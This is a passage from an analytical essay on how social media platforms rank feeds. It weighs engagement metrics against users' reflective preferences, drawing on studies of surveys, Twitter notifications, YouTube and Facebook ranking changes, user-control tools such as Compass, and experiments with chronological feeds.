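Someone who thinks of herself as serious may rate a lecture above a comedy that she enjoyed more. Asking her privately about a specific video right after she watches it reduces this bias compared with asking what she generally wants from her feed, but doesn't remove it, because she may believe her own answer.

Researchers can instead ask how a post would affect other people. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get significantly different results when they ask whether a post would anger other people rather than whether it angers the user. The question about others is easier to answer honestly, but the answers are guesses about strangers. Similarly, a person may like a post about her favourite footballer without thinking that it is good for the world. Ranking her feed by what she thinks is good for the world would replace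 her preference about what to see with her opinion about society.

Answers also bunch at the top of the scale. Workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 out of 5, and thought "worth your time" was too easy a standard to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube once addressed this by making four of the five answers favourable: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This scale better separates degrees of approval, but people who were mildly disappointed can only choose "not good".

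Companies can also choose survey wording to suit their purposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms tried different questions until they found ones whose answers agreed with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. The company could then use an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision to demote posts. If a platform picks a question because the answers agree with a quality label, that agreement is not independent evidence that users share the label's standard.

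In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three question wordings in a survey of users of a large social media platform. The survey ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 and showed each question under the same conditions. The researchers then tested whether a person's answer about one video improved a prediction of whether that person would return the next day.

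| Question | Answers | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No survey question | – | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The question about interests, which Facebook's Reels model uses, hardly helped. The researchers conclude that asking about future intentions measures something that the other questions don't, and they built a ranking model on the answers. The model boosts videos whose predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76 and demotes those below 0.38. In a 14-day test, reports and "not interested" responses fell.

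This is the best of the three questions for a company that wants people to come back. It may be the worst for detecting a gap between appetite and reflective preference, because someone who can't stop watching prank videos will truthfully answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question at least lets her indicate that she wishes she wouldn't return, even though she will. That question's failure to predict return could mean that the answers are flattering or careless, or that people go back to things they don't think are worth their time, and the prediction test doesn't show which. Bakhshi and colleagues themselves caution that returning the next day doesn't establish long-run value.

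### Working backwards from "See less often"

Some researchers have tried to infer what people value without asking them about each item. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter notifications. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden variable. To infer it, they chose one action, pressing "See less often", and assumed that nobody does this on a notification they value.

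A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one such anchor can help interpret other actions. Suppose people value half the notifications they get and press the button on 1% of all notifications. Because they never press it on the half they value, they must press it on 2% of the rest. If they press it on only 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, that 2% rate implies that 5% (0.1/2) of the retweeted ones were unwanted and the other 95% were valued.

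This simple version breaks down if people have to open a notification before deciding that they dislike it. Suppose they press the button on 3% of the notifications they open. The same calculation would imply that 150% of those were unwanted. The researchers ran into related problems on the real data. Their simplest model, which treated the actions as independent of one another once value was known, produced impossible negative probabilities for most actions. A second model took into account that some actions require others, as a reply requires opening the notification first. This removed most of the negative figures, but the model still implied that most actions made it less likely that the user valued the notification. The researchers corrected that by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification. The full method makes three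 assumptions about the button:

1. Pressing it gives some information about value, whatever else the user has done.
2. Pressing it doesn't cause any of the other recorded actions.
3. Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether she opened the notification first adds nothing about whether she valued it.

The researchers also needed to know how often people open notifications they value and how often they open ones they don't. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Some random notifications must have been welcome, so the estimate is rough. They also warn that if the algorithm had been trained to increase clicks, people might click more on its choices without valuing them more.

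| What the user did | Estimated chance that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 65% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watched a video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

A platform could rank by this probability instead of by weights that engineers choose by hand, and update it as behaviour changes. The method can also pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. For example, spending a long time on Twitter was strong evidence of value (91%) if the user had opened the app from the notification, but much weaker evidence (64%) if she was already in the app when she clicked the notification, because it hadn't brought her there.

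The 93% for replies seems inconsistent with the later audit of X, in which replies were almost unrelated to people's values. The two studies covered different parts of the service several years apart, and people may value the chance to answer a post whose values they don't share. The choice of anchor may also explain some of the difference. Dan would be unlikely to press "See less often" on an argument he was trying to win, so the method would count his replies as evidence that he valued it. The button is a better measure of annoyance than of temptation. Measuring temptation would require another anchor, perhaps a user's statement the next morning that she regretted a session.

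### Impulses that fade and reasons to return

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits instead. They assume that an item affects later visits in two ways. The pull of an impulse wears off quickly, while the usefulness of an item keeps bringing the person back. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. In simplified form:

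rate of visits = usual rate + Σ (impulse × fast decay + utility × slow decay)

The sum covers everything the user has seen before. Suppose the impulse part halves every three hours and the utility part every ten days. A prank video initially adds 1 visit a day through impulse and 0.02 through utility, while a clear guide to mending a bicycle initially adds 0.1 through impulse and 0.2 through utility.

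| Time since viewing | Extra visits a day from the prank | Extra visits a day from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Two days | 0.02 | 0.17 |

A platform that looked only at the first hour would rank the prank higher, but the guide does better once later visits are counted. With enough visits at different delays, the model can estimate the two parts separately, and the platform can rank by utility alone. Users don't have to answer a survey or press a button.

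The method depends on impulse fading faster than utility, so habits are an obvious problem. When the payments in the *Digital Addiction* experiment stopped, people's use stayed lower for weeks, so past use evidently has lasting effects unrelated to usefulness. The model would count a lasting habit as utility. It would also attribute visits prompted by a friend's messages to the guide, unless the platform could account for those messages. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, which can show that it recovers utility when users behave as assumed, but not whether real users behave that way.

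### Checking a measure without a right answer

Nobody can observe people's true reflective preferences, so researchers cannot check the results of any of these methods against them. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure depression or personality, and Milli and colleagues borrow their approach of collecting several kinds of evidence about whether a measure is valid. Researchers can ask whether the recorded actions cover enough of what matters, and interview people about why they took them. For example, some Twitter users pressed the favourite button to save a tweet or end a conversation, so favourites would have made a poor anchor. Researchers can also check whether the results fit reasonable expectations, agree with other measures such as surveys, and lead to fewer complaints when a platform ranks by them.

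The researchers checked their own measure only against expectations, and they had revised the model when earlier versions gave implausible results. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it can also build in the researchers' beliefs. Someone who was sure that replies show value would have seen no reason to correct the 93% figure.

Wellbeing is hard to use as an independent check because ranking changes typically move such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take survey answers from about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting 0.01 would take about 157,000. Narrow questions are more practical. One platform said it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it hard to improve their general wellbeing. A new measure may therefore be useful even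 if it doesn't move wellbeing, and a rise in survey scores doesn't show that the measure captures what people would prefer on reflection.

The same approach can help with the Netflix engineer's puzzle. If Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them cancelled, it could ask those people a few months later whether they were glad they had left. If they had moved to a service with trashier recommendations and were enjoying it, their original answers were probably aspirations. If they had taken up something else and didn't miss Netflix, the new recommendations might have helped them break a habit. Netflix would have little commercial reason to run that survey, since the people it had helped most would no longer be customers.

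## What happened when platforms changed the ranking objective

YouTube and Facebook have changed their ranking objectives several times since 2012, and the results are the closest thing to a test of the argument on live services. The companies announced some of these results, and others appeared in leaked documents. Few include sample sizes or margins of error, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

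### YouTube's move from views to minutes, and then to stars

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team valued views above everything else, according to VideoNuze. Engineers told a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views surged, but people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. In a later post for YouTube, Goodrow illustrated the problem with someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a thumbnail that seems to show them but finds a fan talking about the match in his bedroom, then tries another video and finds another fan. Each failed attempt added a view, so the system could score well even when she repeatedly failed to find what she wanted.

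According to Business Insider, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations on 15 March 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, but just as many people visited the site, and they watched for longer. YouTube began to apply the same principle to search that October.

Clicks had been a poor target, and YouTube lost a fifth of its views when it replaced them with watch time. In a 2012 statement, the company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with the videos they found. It also expected this to bring its partners more revenue, and it hoped to become the most important medium in more people's lives, at a time when the average household watched several hours of television a day. Watch time was now both the target and the evidence of success, so a rise in it couldn't show whether people were glad they had spent the extra hours watching.

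Goodrow admitted in 2021 that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube had added a measure it calls "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. A model predicts the ratings of people who weren't surveyed. The measure excludes time spent on long videos that viewers don't rate highly, but like ordinary watch time it still favours longer videos.

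Goodrow did not report how the new measure affected total viewing, but he gave a figure for a related change, the demotion of salacious and tabloid-style videos. Over two and a half months, watch time rose by 0.5% compared with a version that placed no limits on them. The gain is small, but it shows that a company can sometimes demote tempting material without losing viewing.

People may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, as Goodrow acknowledged, and collecting more star ratings wouldn't correct for this. Fortune (2019) quoted Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, on the loyal fans who give glowing survey answers about creators whom critics find troubling. YouTube therefore lets trained evaluators overrule satisfaction ratings on news and information, and a model extends their judgements to other videos. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019,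 the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. An informed viewer might well approve of not being shown a false medical claim, but the evaluators judge the video rather than what a particular viewer would want, so YouTube is applying its own standard.

In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that the system is designed for long-term value to the user, measured by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered that value. PPC Land reports him as saying that no signal has a fixed weight. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like or dislike for more on a phone, where it is easier to give. Another YouTube employee interviewed him, and he offered almost no data.

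One of his examples shows how hard it is to act on both survey answers and behaviour. Viewers complain in surveys that they see the same recommendations too often, so YouTube tested a limit of eight appearances per video. But people sometimes click on a video after ignoring it several times. Someone who opens it on the eighth appearance may have been worn down by the repetition, or may not have had time to watch it before.

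### Facebook's headlines

El-Arini and Tang (2014) reported in *News Feed FYI* that clickbait headlines, which withhold information, drew many clicks and so rose in Facebook's feed. But when Facebook surveyed users before acting on clickbait, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

After learning from the survey that clicks were misleading, Facebook looked for other behaviour that would tell the two kinds of headline apart, rather than ranking by the survey answers. If people clicked on a link and came straight back, or if many clicked but few went on to like the post or comment on it, the link would now rank lower.

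The gap between what people clicked and what they said they preferred is good evidence for premise 3, though the survey covered headlines in general, not regret over particular articles. The correction was also imperfect, because a reader who finds the date of an election in ten seconds comes straight back, satisfied. The problem persisted after Facebook changed the ranking again in 2015 to count the time people spent reading inside the feed, and in August 2016 the company announced another measure against clickbait, very similar to the first. Fortune (2016) asked whether Facebook should follow what people do or what they say they want.

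### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook made its largest change in January 2018, when Zuckerberg told product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than talking to other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second reason for the change. Likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. The new target, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant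 comment or a reshare with text. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely people were connected.

The case that alarmed the publisher BuzzFeed was its own post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, those comments and shares earned as many points as 545,000 likes, or 870,000 if everyone who shared the post added text.

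Facebook put the first version together in just over a month. CNN quotes an internal note in which someone asked how anyone could use rigorous research to set the weights in that time. A spokeswoman replied that the company had done a significant amount of research and tested several versions.

Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments declined more slowly than before, and in tests in August 2018 the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Political parties adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even balance of positive and negative to 80% negative as a result.

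Daily use went up while many people said the feed had got worse, which is the most important result for the argument about proxies. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how many people said it was worse, and the change promoted both posts from friends and posts that provoked comments, which may have had opposite effects. Still, Facebook had set out to replace passive consumption with something more valuable, and it measured that value by counting another kind of engagement.

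Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each of five new emoji reactions, including "angry", five times as heavily as a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline singles out anger when "love" had the same weight. This is a fair point about Facebook's intentions, but weighting the two equally is a problem if an angry face often means that someone dislikes the post.

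Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company eventually cut the weight on "angry" to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), people then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. This signal therefore did not involve the trade-off between reducing harmful content and maintaining activity that staff had debated for years.

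Correcting a score afterwards worked less well than changing how it was calculated. Facebook halved the scores of some posts it considered bad, but a few had scores as high as a billion, so they still ranked at the top after the cut.

### Near the line, and bad for the world

In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note from November 2018, Zuckerberg (2018) described a "natural pattern" in which engagement rises as posts approach the limits of Facebook's rules. On a call with reporters the same day, he said that the pattern seems to hold wherever the company draws the line (transcript in Facebook, 2018). Stricter rules therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because if Facebook banned the most provocative posts, the next most provocative would become the most engaging. He proposed instead to show people less of whatever came close to the line.

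YouTube's experience appears to contradict him. Goodrow wrote that the company had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views than other videos about the shape of the Earth. Both men may be right. Provocation increases comments more than watch time, since someone who is offended may write a reply and then stop watching. YouTube had also been demoting borderline videos for two years by then, which would have reduced their views.

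In the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described experiments that Facebook ran two years after Zuckerberg's note. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be called bad. Engineers trained a model to predict those answers and demoted the posts it predicted users would call bad.

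The first version reduced objectionable content but also the number of times people opened Facebook, which the company calls sessions. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent held up, and Facebook approved this version. An internal summary described the earlier results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". A Facebook spokesman said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

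This is strong evidence about what Facebook was willing to lose sessions for, but weaker evidence about its users. The report doesn't give the size of the fall in sessions, and an opinion about what is bad for the world is different from a preference about what to see. Sessions might have fallen because the stricter feed was duller, less useful, or easier to stop using.

Zuckerberg set a similar limit on changes to the meaningful social interactions (MSI) formula. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted comments from people further down a chain of reshares to boost posts about politics and health. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, he was open to a test but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. In August 2021, after surveys in which users asked for less politics, the company began to reduce the weight of predicted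 comments and shares on political posts more widely.

Meta later ranked political content lower across all its platforms. On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg announced a broad retreat from content moderation in a video that Hendrix (2025) transcribed, and the company moved to bring political posts back. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) described the earlier change as giving up engagement to avoid controversy, and questioned how Meta could restore politics while keeping the feed "friendly and positive".

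Facebook's ranking has nonetheless come to rely more on surveys. Facebook (2021) described a feed that still predicted likes, shares and other actions, but gave more weight to the actions people said were more meaningful and worth their time. By 2026, its ranking of Reels also predicted survey answers directly. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment in which academics and Meta employees use volunteers' feedback to adjust their feeds over several months. X has stayed closer to the old approach, and the score in its 2026 code is made up of predicted actions.

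### The case for engagement, by way of retention

A defender of engagement-based ranking can accept most of this history and still argue that companies want people to come back for years, and will give up clicks to get that, as YouTube did in 2012. Clickbait and spam get clicks but put people off, so a company that cares about retention already has a reason to demote them. On this view, engagement is a convenient means to retention, and it works better than the alternative critics most often propose.

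There is good evidence that people use platforms more when feeds are ranked by engagement rather than chronologically. In companies' experiments, engagement ranking typically brings in 1% to 9% more daily users. In a study of the 2020 American election summarised by Tech Policy Press, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed to see whether it would make them less polarised. Over three months, those users spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

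Ranking may also reduce the number of unwanted posts people see. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users engaged much less and hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is a fairly clear sign that someone doesn't want to see it.

In an interview with Hendrix (2024) titled *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, one of the researchers behind the 2024 workshop on non-engagement signals, argues that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. Unlike someone deciding whether to click, they have also had hours away from the feed to think.

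How well return visits show that users value a feed depends on what else brings people back. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user returns whenever she expects any gain, so she returns as reliably to a feed worth 0.1 to her as to one worth 5. A real platform would lose some users if its feed got worse, but the rest would keep returning and get less out of it.

Habit weakens the link further. A feed that builds a strong habit will show good retention partly because of what people did last month.

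Every comment a user writes sends somebody a notification, and some of those people come back to reply. This may help explain why Facebook's daily use rose in 2018 while opinions of the feed fell. It also complicates A/B tests, because people outside the test group receive comments from people inside it, so comparing the two groups misses part of the effect.

Retention also responds slowly to ranking changes. Stray describes a 2019 Facebook experiment that removed quality signals from some users' ranking, including predictions of whether a post was clickbait and whether its source was authoritative. Those users ended up using the platform less, so the signals helped retention. But Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says the signals reduced engagement at first and the benefit took two years to appear.

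A hypothetical example shows how a team could miss such an effect. Suppose a new ranking immediately raises each person's time on the app by 2%, but makes an extra 0.25% of users leave every month. After one month, total time is up by about 1.7%, so the change would look like an improvement in a four-week test. The gain disappears after eight months. After two years, total time is about 4% lower than it would have been, and by then the team has shipped dozens of other changes and may not know which one caused the decline.

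The 2019 experiment is also limited as evidence for the defence. Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one shows that ranking helps people find things they want, but not that engagement alone is the best target. Stray thinks that no large platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2015. So retention gives companies a reason to remove clickbait and scams, which almost everyone resents. They have much less reason to remove something that people enjoy and return to but wish they didn't.

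### Choosing a weight

A team can give survey answers more influence without abandoning engagement by adding predicted answers to the ranking score, as Facebook and TikTok do. The team can adjust the weight on these predictions, *w*, which sets how much engagement it will give up for a better predicted answer. Engineers A/B test different weights and compare how long people stay and how they rate a sample of posts. The following results are invented. They start with 1,000 people and assume that the company earns either half a cent from advertising per minute of use or a subscription of $10 a month.

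| *w* | Minutes a day per user | Posts rated worth the time | Users left after three months | Advertising income per day | Subscription income per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 800 | $240 | $8,000 |
| 0.5 | 59.5 | 56% | 806 | $240 | $8,060 |
| 1 | 58 | 60% | 810 | $235 | $8,100 |
| 2 | 54 | 63% | 805 | $217 | $8,050 |
| 4 | 47 | 64% | 780 | $183 | $7,800 |

Raising *w* from 0 to 0.5 reduces daily use by half a minute and increases the share of worthwhile posts by six percentage points. At low weights, the survey term mostly changes the order of posts that are about equally engaging, so little engagement is lost. At high weights, it replaces very engaging posts with much less engaging ones, and it increasingly favors posts whose survey answers the model has overestimated. Going from 2 to 4 therefore reduces daily use by seven minutes and increases the share of worthwhile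 posts by only one percentage point.

The experiment shows the available trade-offs, but the company still has to decide how many minutes a day it would give up for each additional point. If it would give up one minute, it should choose a weight of 1, because the next increase would lose 1.33 minutes per point gained. If it would give up two, it should choose a weight of 2.

Companies often set a limit instead, as Facebook did when it refused to lose sessions or MSI, and then take the highest weight that stays within it. A team that may not reduce minutes by more than 1% must stop at a weight of 0.5. If its only rule is that no more users may leave than before, it can go up to 2. The metric a company chooses to protect can therefore matter more than the quality of its survey. The highest survey ratings don't settle the choice of weight either, because none of the columns measures reflective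 preference.

### What advertising and subscriptions reward

In the table, a company funded by advertising earns most at a weight of 0, though moving to 0.5 would cost it only about 20 cents a day. Above 0.5, every further improvement in the ratings costs it money. A subscription company would choose a weight of 1, because a subscriber pays the same whether she watches for 58 minutes or 60, while an advertiser pays for each extra minute.

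Advertising income doesn't always rise and fall with engagement. When a Facebook researcher turned off most of the ranking for some users in 2018, the company made more money from them, even though they engaged less and hid more posts. People see more advertisements when they have to scroll further to find something interesting. Facebook kept its ranking and gave up some immediate income, presumably because it expected frustrated users to leave over time.

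Goodrow points out that many advertisers refuse to appear next to borderline videos, so YouTube loses potential revenue when someone watches one. This discourages YouTube from promoting conspiracy theories, but it doesn't help a viewer who stays up too late watching harmless cooking videos.

In an interview with Vox (2018), Zuckerberg called the argument that a company can't care about people who don't pay it "extremely glib". His decisions partly support him, since he announced the change to meaningful social interactions (MSI) expecting people to spend less time on Facebook. But the company had adopted MSI partly because falling engagement threatened the business, and it later protected the metric from fixes.

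With subscriptions, a company would no longer be paid for each extra minute, but it would still care how many minutes people spend. Cancellations are rare and slow to show up, so a subscription service needs an earlier signal. Netflix has used viewing time because members who watch more are less likely to cancel. A company also earns as much from subscribers who stay out of habit or fear of missing out as from those who stay because they value the service. In the table, neither business would choose the weight with the best ratings.

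Charging would also exclude some people. Facebook told the US Senate that it relies on advertising so that the service can be free for everyone, including people who couldn't afford to pay. A user who can't pay $10 a month may prefer a free feed that wastes some of her time to no feed at all, and could well still prefer it on reflection.

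## Giving users control over the feed

Some platforms have begun to let users say what they want their feeds to contain, much as drivers enter a destination into satellite navigation. The platform then no longer has to guess their goals, which largely answers the charge of paternalism. But a request may be hasty, out of date or based on a flattering self-image, and the platform still has to work out what the user meant.

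### Editing a list and writing to the algorithm

Instagram introduced Your Algorithm in the United States in December 2025. The feature uses AI to list the topics that a person's Reels feed is tuned to show, and the person can edit the list or add to it. According to Leech's *How to train your algorithm* (2026), by 9 January 2026 Instagram was also testing the feature for search and planned to extend it to the home feed, more countries and more languages.

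Users of Threads, Instagram's sister app, had been jokingly writing posts that began "Dear Threads algo", and in December Meta started testing a feature that acts on such requests. The resulting changes to the feed are temporary, and other people can see and repost requests made from public profiles. Only some users had access to the feature when Leech was writing.

Your Algorithm shows people a list of their inferred interests, which they could otherwise only guess at. The 17-year-old whose feed had filled up with proms could have found that topic on the list and removed it. But people can't express every complaint by removing topics. Dan may want plenty of football but no arguments about referees. Someone who regrets watching until one in the morning has no topic to remove if she likes everything on her list.

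A written request can be more specific, such as when Threads users asked not to see spoilers about the end of *Stranger Things*. But making the request in public gives people a reason to ask for what they want others to think they read. Requests also expire, which keeps a passing interest from shaping someone's feed for months but means users have to renew requests that reflect lasting preferences.

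### Forgotten settings and feeds that drift

Platforms offered buttons such as "not interested" long before these features, and people seldom used them. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, review the research on why. Many people never find the settings pages, and those who do set something up tend to forget about it. People who press a button in the feed often can't tell whether it did anything, and earlier research suggests that negative feedback has little effect on YouTube. When platforms let users build their own feeds, only a small fraction do. This doesn't show that the rest are content, since people can dislike their feeds and still not want to spend time adjusting them.

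Even a request that works at first may lose its effect, because the system keeps learning from behaviour. Suppose a platform treats a written request for science videos as equal to 100 watched videos. If the user then watches 50 videos a day, mostly about football, her request makes up half of the evidence after two days and a sixth of it after ten. The platform could give the request more weight, but then it would keep recommending science videos even if she had lost interest in them. Her viewing can't show whether she has changed her mind or given in to temptation, so the platform would have to ask her again.

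### An extension that asks while people scroll

Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, prompts users to refine their stated preferences as they watch. A user types a short title such as "scientific fun facts" and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a list of the kinds of video it might cover. As she scrolls, Compass compares each upcoming video with the list and prompts her about doubtful cases. If she says that a clip about human culture counts as a fun fact, human culture goes on the list. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. From time to time, it also summarises her recent viewing and suggests preferences based on the patterns.

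Compass steers YouTube's recommendations by simulating engagement rather than by re-ranking them. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the user's feed over 48 hours match something she wants more of, Compass searches for such videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them. YouTube's system learns from this activity as if it were hers. If the feed is slow to change, Compass inserts a matching video directly. It also deletes videos she wants to avoid before they appear. In Shirali's model, a listener had to turn down songs she loved to train an algorithm to play calm music. Software like Compass could train the algorithm for her while she kept listening to the songs she loved.

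Barua and colleagues tested the extension with 15 people recruited through personal connections and word of mouth. They aimed to recruit mostly people aged 18 to 24, because that group watches the most short videos. Eight participants used Compass. The other seven used a version without prompts, in which they had to open a separate page to write or change a preference. That version simulated engagement once for each new "See More" preference, then again only when the user pressed a button. Participants received $80 and used the extension on their own computers for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days.

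| Average per person | Compass | Version without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated engagement | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rating of their control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 |

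The first row is the best evidence that separate controls fail. The seven people without prompts refined a preference only once in total, and one forgot that the extension existed. They had been given an hour-long introduction and were being paid, so ordinary users would probably do even less. Compass users made most of their refinements without leaving the feed, and the usability scores suggest that the prompts didn't annoy them much.

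The higher share of matching videos is less surprising, because Compass aims for that figure and inserted 107 videos to help reach it. It does show that software can bring a feed into line with what people wrote, even without the platform's cooperation. The watch time is more interesting, because matching videos made up 49% of the Compass feeds but accounted for 59% of the time people spent watching. If the preferences had been only aspirations, people would have skipped these videos, as Ben skips his documentary. They may have watched more dutifully than usual because researchers were recording them, but the result suggests that what people say they want and what they feel like watching often agree once a feed has looked for videos that satisfy both.

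The study provides less evidence on whether people preferred these feeds on reflection. Compass users rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but neither difference was statistically significant, and with 15 people only a large difference would have been. The two groups also saw similar amounts of content they wanted to avoid, which is unsurprising because both versions filtered it out. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive.

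Another limit is that people rarely mentioned compulsive use, pacing or variety in their preferences. They asked for topics such as "Beatles History", "New York Restaurants" and "Champions League", and asked to avoid AI-generated, low-quality or violent videos. Someone could fill her feed with excellent Beatles history and still watch for an hour longer than she meant to. Compass also suggests preferences based on what people have been watching, so a user who accepts a suggestion may be turning a habit into a stated preference without much thought.

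Interpreting plain language also adds some error. Barua and colleagues had participants judge whether 408 videos matched preferences they had written, then scored several matching methods on combined precision and recall (maximum 1). Matching videos to the user's own title scored 0.76. Expanding the title with a language model first, as Compass does, lowered the score to 0.68. Adding two example videos raised the scores to 0.79 and 0.73 respectively. The researchers kept the expansion because it gives users a list they can inspect and correct. The lower score is a reasonable trade if users do correct the list, as Compass users evidently did.

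### Removing the ranking

A much simpler control lets users turn the ranking off. The best-known test is a study from the 2020 election, which Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023. In that study, a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram and substantially changed the mix of political content they saw, but it did not detectably change their polarisation or political attitudes.

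Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its earlier effects. Their experiment is the one whose political result fits the audits of X. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some users therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

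| Effect of the switch | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 percentage points | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | No significant effect |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2 (not significant) |

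Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept following them after switching the algorithm off. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what someone would have chosen without the algorithm. But following an account is more deliberate than pausing over a post, so those choices may still deserve some respect.

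Neither switch significantly changed people's wellbeing. The experiment measured people's use of the platform and their politics more than their preferences. A separate study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that moving hostile political posts up or down within X's algorithmic feed did affect how people felt about the other side. Changing what a ranking promotes may therefore do more than removing the ranking.

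### What people tell pollsters

When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 24% were already using X's chronological feed, although the algorithmic feed was the default. In YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, a larger share of Americans, 46%, said they preferred chronological feeds, while 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones.

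Part of the gap between 24% and 46% may come from defaults, which people often keep even when they don't like them. The two figures also describe different groups in different years, and switching feeds changes what a person sees, while answering a poll does not.

The heavy users' answers have several possible explanations. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that they adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, they resemble Sunstein's Mary with her health plan, and their approval is weak evidence of which feed is better for them. Or some people may use social media more because the algorithm suits them. Age could also explain the pattern. An earlier YouGov poll found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. Young people are also heavier users, at least of short videos.

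Polls that ask people to pick one feed also don't show how many would accept either. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, an older survey, 76% rated chronological display as good for a platform to have and 48% said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24% approved of both. The survey described the algorithm as taking account of a user's interests and behaviour, a post's popularity and the engagement it receives. Someone who rejects that description might still welcome a feed ranked by what users found worthwhile a few days later, which would also be algorithmic. The polls are good evidence that many people dislike the usual default, or at least the idea of it, but poor evidence that they would choose a chronological feed after trying the alternatives.

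### What lawmakers ask platforms to offer

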